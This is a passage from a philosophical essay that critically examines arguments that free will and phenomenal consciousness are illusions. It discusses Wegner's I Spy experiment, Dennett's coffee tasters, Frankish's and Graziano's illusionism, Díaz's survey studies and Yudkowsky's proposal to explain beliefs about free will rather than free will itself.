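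Some defenders of the illusion view no longer rely on the readiness potential. *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism* (2026) grants that it may not mark a true starting point, but cites evidence that brain activity encodes people's decisions seven to ten seconds before they are aware of deciding. The evidence comes from a 2008 brain-scanning experiment in which people chose between a left and a right button. The researchers could predict the choice about 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing, which looks more like a slight leaning towards one button than a decision already made. Surgeons' recordings from inside patients' brains have allowed predictions more than 80% accurate at 700 ms before the reported decision. But that experiment also looked back from movements that did happen, and Schurger and colleagues argue that random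 drift can produce this kind of result too.

### Wegner's I Spy experiment

Wegner had a more general reason for doubting the feeling of will. He thought that people infer it. Wegner and Wheatley, in *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), ask the reader to imagine looking at a tree on a windless day. You get the idea that a certain branch is about to move, and it does. A little later you think it will move again, and it moves again. You would soon feel that you were somehow moving it. They think we are in the same position with our own arms and legs. We feel that we willed an act when a thought about it meets three conditions:

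- **Priority:** the thought comes just before the act. Someone who absent-mindedly drives to work on a day off has no such thought and feels little will.
- **Consistency:** the thought fits the act. People who search for water with a forked stick often say that the stick moves by itself, because small movements of their wrists make it jump in ways they didn't expect.
- **Exclusivity:** the thought seems to be the only cause. In one of Wegner's experiments, students with a partner's fingers resting on theirs tried to sense the partner's answers to easy yes-or-no questions and press the right key. The partner hadn't heard any questions. The students got 87% right, so the knowledge must have been their own, but they gave the partner 37% of the credit.

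In the last example, people acted without feeling fully responsible. Wegner and Wheatley designed the I Spy experiment to produce the opposite error. Each of 51 students sat opposite a second "participant" who secretly worked for the experimenters. Both rested their fingertips on a small board on top of a computer mouse and moved a cursor in slow circles over a picture of about 50 toys. Roughly every 30 seconds, the student heard music through headphones as a signal to stop the cursor. The student then rated the stop on a scale from "I allowed the stop to happen" (0) to "I intended to make the stop" (100).

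The student also heard words through the headphones, supposedly as a distraction. On four trials, the confederate steered the cursor to a particular toy, such as a swan, and stopped it there. The student heard "swan" 30 seconds before the stop, 5 seconds before, 1 second before or 1 second after. Ratings were higher when the word came 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop than at the other two times. Ratings averaged 52 for the forced stops and 56 for the stops that students were free to make. On the free stops, hearing the name of a toy didn't make students stop significantly closer to it, so they probably weren't helping to steer on the forced ones.

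The experiment is clever, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Wegner and Wheatley drew. An average rating near the middle of the scale suggests that people were unsure, or thought of the stop as something they had done together. Their hands were on the board, they had heard the music that was their cue to stop soon, and they did intend to stop somewhere. The ratings also measured intention, so they don't show that anyone felt a thought of a swan moving the cursor. The confederate often couldn't force the stop properly, so only 27 to 40 students gave usable ratings at each timing, and only eight did at all four.

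The better-known follow-ups changed the design instead of repeating it. In one, Wegner, Henk Aarts and Ruud Custers asked people to stop a square moving on a screen, which a computer might have stopped instead. People felt more responsible for the stop when the experimenters had primed them with the position where it stopped, which supports the idea that earlier thoughts affect the feeling. Still, according to *The Senses of Agency and Ownership* (2018), only a few studies support Wegner's theory. In the main rival theory, the feeling depends on the brain's predictions of the body's own movements, which would connect it much more closely to what actually moves the hand.

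### From some errors to a general illusion

Even if we grant that the feeling of will can be wrong, Wegner often claimed much more. In *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002), he called our sense of being a conscious agent "technically wrong all the time". He was more cautious in *The mind's best trick*, where he wrote that experiences of will "frequently depart" from the actual causes of action, and in 1999, when he and Wheatley allowed that the two probably match some of the time.

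Wegner and Wheatley support the stronger claim by arguing that the feeling comes from a process of interpretation, separate from the processes that cause the act. An unconscious cause could produce both the thought and the act, as hot weather increases both ice-cream sales and drownings, so we can never be sure that the thought caused the act. But this is only a reason for doubt. They first say that the experience of will is "not conclusive" evidence that the mind caused an action, and shortly afterwards that believing in such causation is an error. They don't explain how they get from the first claim to the second.

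Nahmias (2005) objects that the feeling needn't be an illusion even if Wegner is right about how it arises. We often reach true beliefs by inference. If I hear drops on the roof, I conclude that it's raining. A neighbour with a hose could fool me, but I'm usually right. To show that the feeling of will is always wrong, Wegner needs evidence about ordinary cases, where nobody is secretly steering the mouse. He relied on Libet's experiment because it seemed to provide such evidence, but the work of Schurger and Maoz has weakened that support.

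Mele offers evidence that conscious intentions do affect behavior. Psychologists asked women who strongly intended to examine their breasts for lumps in the next month to write down where and when they would do it. All of them did the examination, compared with 53% of the women with equally strong intentions who hadn't made such a plan. Someone who agrees with Wegner could say that the unconscious brain processes underlying the plan produced the whole effect. That is possible, but then neither this experiment nor the I Spy experiment can settle whether conscious intentions affect behavior.

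Wegner and Wheatley used the same line of research to make a different point, that someone who plans to act when a cue appears may later act automatically, without any feeling of will. Both points can be true. The woman may hardly notice herself starting the examination on Tuesday evening, and still be doing it because of what she consciously decided the week before. In that case conscious thought caused the act, even though the feeling of will was a poor guide to whether it did.

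Wegner replied to critics that the feeling is useful even if it is illusory. He compared it to a ship's compass, which shows the crew where they are heading without steering the ship. In an interview with the psychologist Susan Blackmore, he said that it helps us keep track of which actions are ours and which are other people's. But a compass that was always wrong would be useless, so the feeling must usually be right about who acted. His claim that we are always wrong can therefore only be about how we act, meaning that the conscious thought doesn't cause the action. I Spy doesn't test that claim. It shows that people can be wrong about who stopped the cursor when a confederate is steering, but Wegner thinks the feeling is usually right about who acted.

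The philosopher Clark Glymour thinks Wegner's account doesn't explain why the illusion is so widespread, or why we attribute free action to others as readily as to ourselves. He suggests that we need to assume actions are free in order to learn what causes what. Smoking and lung disease might go together because smoking causes the disease, or because something else causes both. Scientists can rule out the second possibility by deciding who smokes. Similarly, a child who shakes a rattle and hears a noise can learn that shaking causes the noise only if she assumes that nothing else caused both.

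Glymour presents this as an explanation of an illusion, but it gives us a reason to think that part of the belief is true. Learning by doing works well, so the assumption behind it must usually be correct. But such learning requires only that the child's action and its effect have no hidden cause in common, and the action can still have any number of earlier causes.

### From an illusion to no free will

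If Wegner were right that conscious thoughts never cause anything we do, this would rule out free will only if free will requires conscious thoughts to have effects. Some compatibilists could deny that it does, and say that the woman who kept the wallet acted freely because her desires and her grasp of the reasons produced the act, whether or not she was conscious of them at the time. Still, many people would find it disturbing to learn that thinking something over never affects what they do, and Nahmias himself counts this as a more serious threat to free will than determinism. But the evidence supports only a weaker claim, that we are sometimes wrong about which acts are ours and often vague about when we decided, and this is compatible with our controlling what we do.

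The acts in these experiments are also odd tests of responsibility, because nobody deserves blame for flexing a wrist at one moment rather than another. *Action fluency and conscious intention* (2026) describes a proposal that voluntary action combines several features, including awareness of the act, the lack of an immediate external trigger, and responsiveness to reasons. Most neuroscientific studies have examined just one of these features, and Libet deliberately left out responsiveness to reasons.

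Blackmore cites both Libet and Wegner against free will, but in *Living without free will* (Blackmore 2013) she rejects free will in the sense of decisions that have no earlier causes. The experiments add little to the case against free will in that sense, because anyone who thinks the mind is physical already expects brain activity to precede a decision, and would expect it even if Libet had found that the urge and the readiness potential started together.

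Wegner told Blackmore that he lived as if he had free will, and he thought almost everyone who is happy and healthy does the same. Blackmore tries not to live this way. On a cold December evening, she sits by the fire while thoughts about the rain and the village's Christmas lights come and go, until she finds herself reaching for her coat. She says she has lost the feeling of free will. But she still weighs reasons, acts on them and accepts responsibility for the consequences, so a compatibilist could say she still has free will.

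## Frankish's case that phenomenal consciousness is an illusion

Wegner thought that the feeling of willing an act misleads people about what causes the act, but he assumed that they do have the feeling. Illusionists about consciousness think people are also wrong about what feelings are. On their view, someone with toothache really is in a bad state, wants it to end and isn't making it up. But the pain only seems to have a private, indescribable awfulness beyond this.

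### Rey's doubts and Dennett's coffee tasters

In 1983, the philosopher Georges Rey argued that the success of computational theories of the mind gives us a reason to doubt that anyone is conscious. If such a theory explained how people perceive, remember, reason and describe their own states, a machine could do all of these things too, and few people would call it conscious just for that. If we can explain what people do without assuming they have anything the machine lacks, we have no reason to assume they do.

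Rey later distinguished weak consciousness, which consists of computational processes such as attention and inner monitoring, from strong consciousness, which requires something more. Frankish (2016), in *Not Disillusioned*, endorses two of Rey's observations about strong consciousness. The first is that nobody can say what the extra condition is or how to test for it. The second is that we are as sure that other people are strongly conscious as that we are ourselves. Since we can't look into other people's minds, our certainty must come partly from how people behave. A realist, who thinks that phenomenal consciousness exists, might answer that we recognise it in ourselves and then assume that people who behave like us have it too.

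The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1988), in *Quining Qualia*, attacked the concept of qualia itself. He wrote that philosophers traditionally give qualia four special features: they are impossible to put fully into words, they belong to the experience itself and not to its relations with anything else, they are private, and the person who has them knows them directly. Dennett agreed that experiences have properties, but thought that none are special in any of these ways.

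His argument relies on the example of Chase and Sanborn, two Maxwell House coffee tasters whose job is to keep the flavour the same from year to year. Both loved the coffee when they started, about six years ago, and neither likes it now. Chase says it tastes the same but he has become a more sophisticated coffee drinker. Sanborn says his standards haven't changed but the coffee no longer tastes the same to him. Since the other tasters notice no change, he blames his taste buds.

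If a taste is one thing and a person's reaction to it is another, each man could be wrong. The taste Chase gets could have drifted too slowly for him to notice, while his standards stayed the same. Sanborn's standards could have risen without his noticing, so that he remembers the old coffee as better than it was. Or the taste and the standards could both have changed a little. Neither man can settle the matter by concentrating on today's cup, because he has to compare it with a memory that may have changed.

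Other people could test Chase's and Sanborn's claims. If Chase can't recognise the same coffee a few minutes later in a blind tasting, we shouldn't trust his memory of how it tasted six years ago. If physiologists find something wrong in the pathways from Sanborn's tongue, that supports his story. But Dennett argues that such tests can't settle every case. Suppose surgeons rewire Chase's taste buds so that sugar tastes salty and salt tastes sour, and he slowly adapts until he passes every test as well as he did before. Physiologists then discover that the change happened where his brain compares signals from his tongue with memories. Perhaps sugar still tastes salty to him, and his memories of how it used to taste have changed to match. Or perhaps the comparison takes place before the taste arises, and sugar tastes sweet again. The physiology doesn't show where in the process the taste arises,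 and Chase can't tell either.

Dennett concludes that people have no more direct knowledge of whether their qualia have changed than of whether the room has got warmer. Chase's wife raises another difficulty by telling him that adding the dislike changes the experience. If she is right, the taste isn't separate from his reactions to it, so there is no self-contained quale.

The story makes it hard to believe that people know their own qualia infallibly over time, but it doesn't show that there are no qualia. A realist can say that sugar tastes some definite way to Chase even if nobody can find out which, just as there was a definite number of fish in the Atlantic on the day Caesar died. A follower of Dennett could fairly answer that we know how the fish could have been counted, but have no idea what would settle the question about the sugar. Still, the argument mostly concerns comparisons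 over time, and Chase can still say that he knows how the coffee tastes to him now. Dennett asks what the point of saying so is if nothing follows from it, but the claim could be pointless and still be true.

Dennett thought the everyday notion of qualia was too confused to rescue, and that it was "far better, tactically" to declare that there are none. He treated the concept as closer to that of a round square, which is contradictory, than to that of a witch, which merely applies to nothing. But he didn't try to prove a contradiction, and instead told stories meant to shake our confidence in the concept. Philosophers kept the word, and the encyclopedia entry *Qualia* (Kind, 2026) defines qualia as the qualitative or subjective aspects of experience, without mentioning any of the four features. Dennett had already met this milder definition, and replied that it all depends on what "qualitative"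 means.

### What Frankish claims

Keith Frankish popularised the name "illusionism" and gave the view its standard statement. Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, compares consciousness with psychokinesis, the supposed power to move things by thought. Scientists faced with someone who seems to bend spoons this way could accept that the power is real and revise physics to make room for it, accept it but explain it by a known force such as electromagnetism, or look for the trick. Dualists and other "radical realists" take the first approach to consciousness. "Conservative realists" take the second, hoping to explain it with the science we already have. Frankish favours the third, which treats phenomenal consciousness as an illusion and tries to explain how it arises.

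Frankish distinguishes phenomenal from quasi-phenomenal properties. A phenomenal property is a feel, such as the taste of a raspberry, that is supposed to determine what an experience is like. A quasi-phenomenal property is a physical property of a brain state that we typically misrepresent as a feel when we introspect, or notice our own mental states. When a woman looks at a ripe tomato, her brain enters a state with a complicated physical property. When she attends to this state, she represents it as having a simple reddish feel. According to Frankish, only the physical property is real.

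Frankish defends strong illusionism, which allows experiences only quasi-phenomenal properties. Weak illusionism accepts that experiences have phenomenal properties but denies that these are really private or indescribable. Frankish claims only that nothing in our world has phenomenal properties, not that the idea of them is contradictory, so he groups them with witches. In his reply to critics, however, he said that he had perhaps paid too little attention to the charge that the idea makes no sense.

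In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically just like a human being but has no phenomenal consciousness. Frankish has to accept that we are all zombies in this technical sense. But he rejects the usual description of zombies as dark inside, because they would have everything he thinks an inner life consists of: a rich set of sensory states, countless reactions to those states, and awareness of them through a mechanism that makes them seem to have feels.

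Frankish also doesn't want people to stop talking about how things feel. Someone who has just watched *King Lear* may say that Lear's anguish was heart-breaking. It would be silly to correct her by pointing out that there was no anguish on the stage, only an actor's words and gestures. Frankish thinks that everyday talk about the quality of experience is similar, except that most people don't realise they are talking about a fiction.

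Instead of the hard problem, illusionists face what Frankish calls the illusion problem, which is to explain why phenomenal consciousness seems so vividly to exist. They can't say that our introspective states have feels of their own, since they deny that any state has them. Critics object that an illusion is itself an experience. But for Frankish, to be under an illusion of something is to react as one would if it were really there, and in particular to be disposed to believe in it. This doesn't require experiencing a fake feel.

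In *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, Frankish (2024) says his main target is now irreducible subjectivity, the idea that experiences have an aspect only the person having them can know. He accepts that every animal has its own perspective, because its senses pick out what matters to it and it reacts in its own way. Galen Strawson objects that if illusionists are right, nobody has ever suffered. Frankish answers that biologists who rejected the idea of a vital force were not claiming that everyone was dead.

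### Phenomenal properties fit nothing else in science

Frankish's main reason for suspecting an illusion is that phenomenal properties would be unlike anything else scientists have found. Many philosophers say that no physical account could explain them and that only the person who has them can detect them. He thinks it is unwise to overhaul science to accommodate something we know about only through introspection, which might be giving us an odd view of the same physical world.

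It is also hard to explain how feels could cause anything. We assume that the awfulness of a burn makes us pull our hand away and dread the stove afterwards. But if every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, as seems to be the case, there is no causal role left for a non-physical feel. Some realists reply that phenomenal properties are the inner nature of matter and so are involved in all physical causation. Frankish doubts that this works, and thinks that spreading phenomenal properties throughout the universe would be a serious drawback even if it did.

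He adds that if something resists physical explanation and shows up only from one vantage point, the simplest explanation is usually that it is an illusion. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey compares brain states to an ungainly object built by the psychologist Richard Gregory. From one exact angle, the object looks like a solid triangle that could not exist in three dimensions, but anyone who walks around it sees how the effect works. Humphrey thinks that brain states likewise look unremarkable to a neuroscientist but seem to have magical properties when their owner introspects them.

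This is a good argument for suspicion, but how far it should move anyone depends on how likely they think it is that they are wrong about having phenomenal experiences. Frankish says that if there is even a remote possibility of this, the strangeness of consciousness gives us strong reason to conclude that we are wrong. That doesn't seem to follow. Someone might put the chance that she is wrong at one in a million, and the chance that current science has left something out at one in a hundred. She should then conclude that science has left something out. With spoon-bending, a trick is more likely than a gap in science, because conjurors have often bent spoons and nobody has confirmed a case of psychokinesis. So Frankish needs to show that the possibility of error about consciousness is more than remote.

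### Introspection can go wrong

People can remember a feel, talk about it, enjoy it or avoid it only if their minds represent it. Frankish asks us to imagine a creature that has phenomenal properties but cannot represent them. It could not notice its own pains or complain about them. But any representation can be inaccurate, and we have no second inner sense with which to check introspection. When we look at brains from the outside, we don't find the feels that introspection represents. Frankish concludes that, for all we know, introspection represents something that isn't there. He also makes a debunking argument that physical causes would produce our beliefs about phenomenal consciousness whether or not it existed.

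The philosopher David Chalmers, who named the hard problem, rejects the assumption that our knowledge of phenomenal properties depends on representation. He thinks that having such a property already acquaints us with it directly, so we can't be mistaken about it. Frankish replies that this certainty would be useless, because people need a representation to think about the property or mention it to someone, and that representation could be wrong. Chalmers could accept this and still insist that people have the certainty, even if they can't communicate it.

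There is evidence that people misjudge their own experience. In experiments on change blindness, people fail to notice repeated changes of colour in a picture if a brief blank separates the versions. Dennett asks realists whether their experience of the colour was changing before they noticed. If they say it was, then they can be wrong about their phenomenal properties. If they say it changed only once they noticed, then these properties seem to depend on their judgments. If they say they don't know, it is hard to see what could settle the question.

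Susan Blackmore (2016), in *Delusions of consciousness*, describes a similar puzzle. She was walking up a steep hill, paying attention to the rhythm of her steps, when she asked herself what she had been conscious of a moment earlier. She then remembered that two steps back she had looked at her watch and seen that it was nearly noon. She can't say whether she was conscious of this at the time, and she thinks there is no answer. In her view, we believe in a continuous stream of consciousness because whenever we ask "Am I conscious now?" the answer is yes, and we assume that things are the same when we aren't asking.

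These cases show that people are often wrong about how much they experience and for how long. But a realist can accept this and still say that there was something it was like to notice the rhythm. Blackmore doesn't think she is quite an illusionist in Frankish's sense. She calls the theory that people build on their sensations a delusion, but not "the cold, the green or the singing". Wegner's argument from occasional errors about willing had a similar gap.

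### Why in-between views collapse

Most physicalists try to avoid choosing between a mystery and an illusion by saying that feels are real but physical, and that we merely have mistaken ideas about them. Frankish thinks this position is unstable. He calls the traditional, mysterious feels "classic qualia", the modest physical ones "diet qualia", and his own quasi-phenomenal properties "zero qualia". Diet qualia have to be something more than zero qualia, or the view is just strong illusionism. But once we take away privacy, indescribability and the other features of classic qualia, it is hard to say what more there is to them.

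Frankish suspects that when physicalist theories of consciousness succeed, they usually do so by explaining why we believe experiences have a feel, and that their defenders then mistake this for an explanation of the feel itself. For example, one theory holds that an experience has a feel when the brain has a kind of inner perception of it. This can sound right because a creature that perceived its own brain states in this way might well come to think they had some special inner quality, but that explains only why the creature would believe in the quality.

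A physicalist can answer that we don't need to describe the something more, because we can point to it. People could point to water and mean that stuff, whatever it is, before anyone knew about hydrogen and oxygen, and we can likewise point inwardly at the taste of a raspberry. Frankish replies that if we thought of the taste as a mere "something", we wouldn't find it odd that it is physical. It does seem odd, so we must think of the taste as having a particular nature, and physicalists must either explain how a physical state could have that nature or admit that we are wrong to ascribe it. This is a real difficulty for anyone who promises an explanation but, as Frankish admits, it doesn't affect physicalists who are willing to say that feels are physical and that we may never understand how.

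### How a brain could produce the illusion

In his attention schema theory, the neuroscientist Michael Graziano proposes a mechanism that would make people believe in consciousness even if they had no phenomenal properties. Kammerer, in *Can you believe it?*, treats it as one of the two most promising illusionist theories.

Suppose a woman looking for her keys sees them beside a fruit bowl. In her brain, signals about the keys compete with signals about the fruit, the radio and an itchy ankle. The signals about the keys grow stronger and come to guide her hand. This physical process is attention. Her brain also keeps track of what it is attending to, which helps it control that attention. It doesn't need the details of neurons and competing signals to do this, so it builds a simplified model of its own attention, the attention schema. The model contains only the woman, the keys, and a simple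 relation between them called awareness, which Graziano describes as something like a fluid substance.

If we ask her whether she is aware of the keys, she answers from the model and says yes. If we ask what her awareness consists of, she can't name any parts, because the model contains none. She may say that it is something inside her that takes hold of the keys and that it doesn't seem physical. She sincerely and correctly reports what the model contains, but the model is a poor description of what her brain is doing. The explanation never mentions a feel. Graziano concludes, "Consciousness doesn't happen. It's a mistaken construct." He still rejects the label "illusionism", because he wants to keep the word "illusion" for rare malfunctions.

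Frankish says that the illusion doesn't need a spectator inside the brain. Once the brain has produced the simplified representation, its systems react to it in different ways. One produces the words "I can't describe it", and another makes the person want more. On his view, being impressed by the illusion is just the sum of such reactions.

Graziano's account is better at explaining why we believe in awareness in general than why raspberries seem to taste one way and mustard another. Frankish has since suggested an explanation for such differences. Each thing we sense sets off a huge pattern of changes in attention, expectation, motivation and emotion. It would be useful for the brain to monitor these patterns and make simplified models of them, so that each pattern registers as one simple quality with its own meaning. Raspberries and mustard would then seem to have different feels because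 they set off different patterns. Dennett compared this to a computer's desktop, where a user can drag a file to the bin without knowing what happens on the disk. The suggestion is less convincing for the difference between two shades of blue that nobody cares about, and Rey, who is sympathetic to illusionism, thinks that colour experience is especially hard to explain in this way. Frankish admits that illusionists so far have only vague sketches of an explanation.

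### Pereboom on the qualities of experience

Derk Pereboom, who denies free will, has also proposed a more cautious view related to illusionism. Arguably, when we look at a red apple, vision represents the skin as having a quality that resembles our sensation of red. Nothing in the skin resembles that sensation, so vision is wrong about this whenever anyone sees a coloured object. Pereboom suggests that introspection may be wrong in the same universal way, representing experiences as having qualities they lack. He calls this the qualitative inaccuracy hypothesis.

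Pereboom says only that introspection might misrepresent what experience is like. That is enough for his purposes, because a physicalist can then answer the objection that physics can't capture what seeing red is like by saying that seeing red may not be the way introspection represents it. Pereboom also keeps the term "phenomenal properties", which he uses for whatever introspection picks up, whether or not it has the qualities introspection represents. Frankish points out that phenomenal properties in this sense may be merely quasi-phenomenal, so he and Pereboom differ mainly about words here. Scientists who decided that colours depend on the mind still said that apples were red, but they took "red" to name whatever in the apple causes the sensation. We could treat feels in the same way.

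Pereboom borrows an example to show that we can accept errors of introspection. During a student's initiation, fraternity members show him a razor, blindfold him, tell him they are about to cut his throat, and then touch his neck with an icicle. For a moment he thinks he is in pain. Kammerer objects that the student may have misjudged a feeling of cold because he expected pain. Pereboom needs a case where everything seemed to the student exactly as it does in pain, so that careful attention would have made no difference. If we describe the case that way, most of us will say that he really was in pain for a moment.

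### Why the illusion is so hard to disbelieve

We easily accept most illusions once someone explains them. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make the lines look unequal. They still look unequal after we measure them, but nobody finds that paradoxical. People react differently to illusionism about consciousness. François Kammerer collects remarks by philosophers who call the view crazy, and argues that a good illusionist theory has to explain this reaction too. He calls the task of explaining it the illusion meta-problem.

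Graziano's explanation is that our inner model of awareness strongly inclines us to believe in it. Similarly, people once resisted Newton's discovery that white light is a mixture of colours, because the visual system represents white as simple. Kammerer doesn't think the strength of the belief is what matters. He is extremely sure that he has two hands, but he can easily imagine being wrong, for instance because he is dreaming. But when he looks at a friend in a red dress and tries to imagine that he only seems to be experiencing red, he finds it hard to understand what he is supposed to imagine.

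Pereboom's explanation is that we can check our eyes with a ruler but have almost no independent check on introspection. Kammerer answers with a thought experiment in which physicists use up all the gold on Earth to build a detector for a new particle, so no second detector can ever be built. They have no other way to find the particle, but they could easily imagine that the detector is always wrong.

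Kammerer's own answer, in *The illusion of conscious experience*, is that introspection relies on an inborn theory of the mind that we can't choose to give up. According to this theory, the world appears to us through experiences, and we have an illusion of something when our experience is just like the one we have when it is there, but it is absent. This works well for illusions about lines and hands. But an illusion of pain would have to be a state in which we are affected exactly as we are when in pain, without being in pain, and the theory counts being affected in that way as being in pain. So illusionism seems to us to describe someone who is both in pain and not in pain, and it would seem that way even if illusionism were true.

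This is ingenious, and it explains why the difficulty arises with experiences and not with hands. But we would have the same reaction if illusionism really were incoherent, and that is a simpler explanation. Kammerer claims only that illusionists who solve the problem could say their theory predicts that it will seem implausible, so its implausibility shouldn't count against it if there are good independent reasons to believe it. That somewhat weakens remarks like Searle's that no sane person could deny feelings, but it doesn't supply the independent reasons.

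Denying free will doesn't seem to provoke this kind of resistance. Strawson's students mostly accepted his argument against free will, and Blackmore says she no longer feels that she has it. Yet Strawson says that people who deny there is something it is like to be in a mental state "do seem to be out of their minds".

### Do ordinary people have the concept?

Philosophers wrote the remarks that Kammerer collects. If people outside philosophy don't share the concept of phenomenal consciousness, the supposed illusion may be much less widespread than Frankish thinks.

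*Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (Sytsma and Machery 2009) tested this. Philosophers usually say that seeing red and feeling pain obviously have something in common, namely that there is something it is like to do either. *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, a later defence of the study, explains that if this is obvious from experience, ordinary people should group the two together as well. Philosophers and non-philosophers read about human beings and a simple robot called Jimmy, and said whether each saw red or felt pain. Both groups said that humans do both. Most philosophers denied that the robot could do either. Non-philosophers tended to deny that it felt pain but generally agreed that it saw red.

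Sytsma and Machery proposed that ordinary people group experiences by whether they are pleasant or unpleasant, so that pain counts as a feeling in a way that seeing red doesn't. One objection is that "seeing red" can just mean detecting red. A driver might say that a speed camera saw her without thinking that it has an inner life. People who say that Jimmy saw red could likewise mean only that he detected it, and still have the philosophers' concept in mind when they deny that he felt pain.

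Rodrigo Díaz, in *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?*, therefore asked only about pain. In each of his four studies, people recruited online rated how far they agreed that activity in a particular brain region fully explains pain, and that the feeling of pain just is that activity. In the first two studies they also rated the corresponding claims about water and H2O. The table gives the share who agreed in the first three studies, counting 4 or higher on a scale from 1 to 6 as agreement.

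| What participants read first | Participants | Brain activity fully explains pain | Pain just is brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscientists have found that activity in this region varies with the pain | 58 | 81% | 79% |
| The same text, a shorter version, or nothing | 64 | 81% | 77% |
| It is controversial whether pain and brain activity are the same thing | 60 | 47% | 57% |

In the first study, the average rating for "fully explains" was 4.38 for both pain and water. In the second, people agreed somewhat more about water than about pain, but the amount they had read made no significant difference. Agreement fell when Díaz told participants that the question was controversial. He then looked at the reasons people gave for denying that pain just is brain activity. Fifteen answers were that pain is something more than brain activity, and fifteen were that the science was incomplete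 or weak, although the people sorting the answers often disagreed about how to classify them.

In the last study, Díaz asked 119 people whether there was a gap between pain and brain activity and whether one explained the other. On the combined score, 41% leaned towards seeing a problem, 48% leaned the other way and 11% were in the middle. People with a lower opinion of the research were more likely to see a problem. Scores for reflective thinking and attention to one's own feelings made no significant difference.

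Díaz takes this to suggest that there is no hard problem, but that doesn't follow, because a fact can be hard to explain even if most people don't find it puzzling. Most people see nothing puzzling in the dark night sky, for example, but it took modern cosmology to explain why an endless universe full of stars wouldn't light it up. His measure of attention to one's feelings was also crude, since it consisted of three statements such as "Being in touch with emotions is essential". And the results don't fit well with people's mixed answers about consciousness in *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness*.

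The studies make it doubtful that everyone finds consciousness mysterious. Frankish can accept that, because someone who agrees that pain just is brain activity may still think that it has a simple, unmistakable feel, and may never have wondered how the two fit together. On this reading, most of Díaz's participants are conservative realists without knowing it. But illusionists do need ordinary people to believe in feels of some kind. Frankish suspects that the illusion evolved. If only people who had studied philosophy believed in phenomenal properties, he might still be right that there are none, but the belief would be a mistake learned from philosophy, and there would be no illusion for Graziano's mechanism to explain.

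## Explaining the belief instead of the thing

Graziano's theory is meant to explain why people say they are conscious, and the explanation would work whether or not they are. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, recommends a similar approach to any question that seems impossible to answer. His *Righting a Wrong Question* (2008) suggests replacing "Why do I have free will?" with "Why do I think I have free will?" It treats the questions of why we are conscious and why reality exists the same way. Even if there is no free will and the original question has no answer, the new one must have one, because the belief is a real event in someone's head and something caused it.

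### Socks and mirages

Yudkowsky tries the method on his belief that he is wearing socks. He believes it because he sees them, and he sees them because light bounces off them and causes his eyes to send signals to his brain. The light bounces off the socks because he is wearing them, and he put them on to keep his feet warm. The socks are among the causes of the belief, so tracing the belief back to its causes confirms it.

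A desert traveller's belief that there is a lake ahead also has causes. Light from the sky bends in the hot air near the ground and reaches her eyes from below, as it would if water had reflected it. This explanation doesn't involve a lake, so it explains her belief away.

True and false beliefs both come from processes in the brain, so finding the process behind a belief doesn't count for or against it. This applies to the process of interpretation that Wegner proposed to explain the feeling of will.

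Yudkowsky doesn't accept "I believe in free will because I have it" as an explanation of the belief. He points out that we can break the story about the socks into steps that don't puzzle anyone, such as light hitting an eye, and asks where in the brain the sensor for free will is and how it works. One reader objected that Yudkowsky had skipped a step himself, because he didn't say how a brain recognises socks from any angle, with or without holes. That seems right, and it shows that we shouldn't demand a complete chain of steps before we accept a belief. The Romans knew they were wearing sandals without knowing what a retina does. But the objection doesn't make "because I have it" an explanation.

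Yudkowsky thinks that philosophers usually stop too early. According to *Dissolving the Question* (2008), even a perfect proof that free will is impossible would not explain what goes on in the head of someone who thinks she has it. Saying that hunter-gatherers who believed in free will were more optimistic and so had more children explains at best why the belief spread, not how a brain produces it.

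Yudkowsky's model is the old argument about whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. Two people can agree that the air vibrates and that nobody hears anything, yet still feel that a question remains. Yudkowsky suggests that the mind uses "sound" as a central label that links several features, so that it can guess one from another. Once we know all the features, we no longer need the label, but we still want to know whether it applies. Someone who understands this should stop feeling that a question remains.

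Yudkowsky treats the loss of that feeling as the sign of a finished explanation. But people also stop wondering when they accept a bad explanation, so the sign is unreliable. He admits that people can wrongly believe they have finished.

### Why several options seem open

Yudkowsky gave his readers the homework of writing a "stack trace" for free will, a programming term for a list of the steps that brought a program to its current state. The computer scientist John McCarthy had already sketched an answer in *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2005). He suggests that the part of us that chooses could be deterministic, but that it lists its options using a theory of the world in which more than one thing can happen. On his account, we feel free because we can notice this list by introspection.

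Yudkowsky gives his own answer in *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008). To decide what to do, the woman who finds a wallet on a bus has to work out what would happen if she gave it to the driver and what would happen if she kept it. Her brain can't skip straight to the action it will end up producing, because it finds out which action that is only by comparing the two options. Until it has finished, it has to treat both as things she can do.

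Some of the earliest AI programs planned by starting from the present situation, keeping a list of the situations they could reach, and extending the list until it included the goal. Someone planning a drive from San Jose similarly knows that she can get to San Francisco before she knows whether going there will help her reach her destination. Yudkowsky thinks that "I could do that" is what it feels like when the brain marks an option as reachable.

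So the woman could return the wallet in the sense that she would if she wanted to. In the same sense, a contented man on a cliff could jump, even if the state of his brain means he will never want to, making it physically impossible that he will. Yudkowsky warns that "could" can also mean that something has some chance of happening, as when we say a man could have a heart attack at any time, which doesn't mean he would have one if he wanted to.

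This also suggests why determinism seems threatening. The brain has another mark for options it has ruled out. When people hear that only one future is possible, they take it to mean that every option but one is ruled out, which clashes with how their brains have to treat the options in order to choose. Yudkowsky compares this with a coin that has landed but that nobody has looked at. The 50% chance of heads describes our ignorance, since the coin is already one way up.

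In *Thou Art Physics* (2008), Yudkowsky blames a second mistake, picturing yourself and physics as rival causes of the future, so that whatever physics settles is no longer up to you. News stories claiming that your brain, not you, made a choice rely on the same picture. But the woman's thoughts consist of physical events, as a hand consists of a palm, fingers and a thumb, and nobody asks whether the hand or the fingers and thumb picked up the cup. He thinks control requires some determinism, because she couldn't control a choice that didn't follow from her own wants and thoughts. His diagnosis fits Nahmias and Murray's experiment, in which many participants said that in a deterministic universe people's decisions have no effect on what they do.

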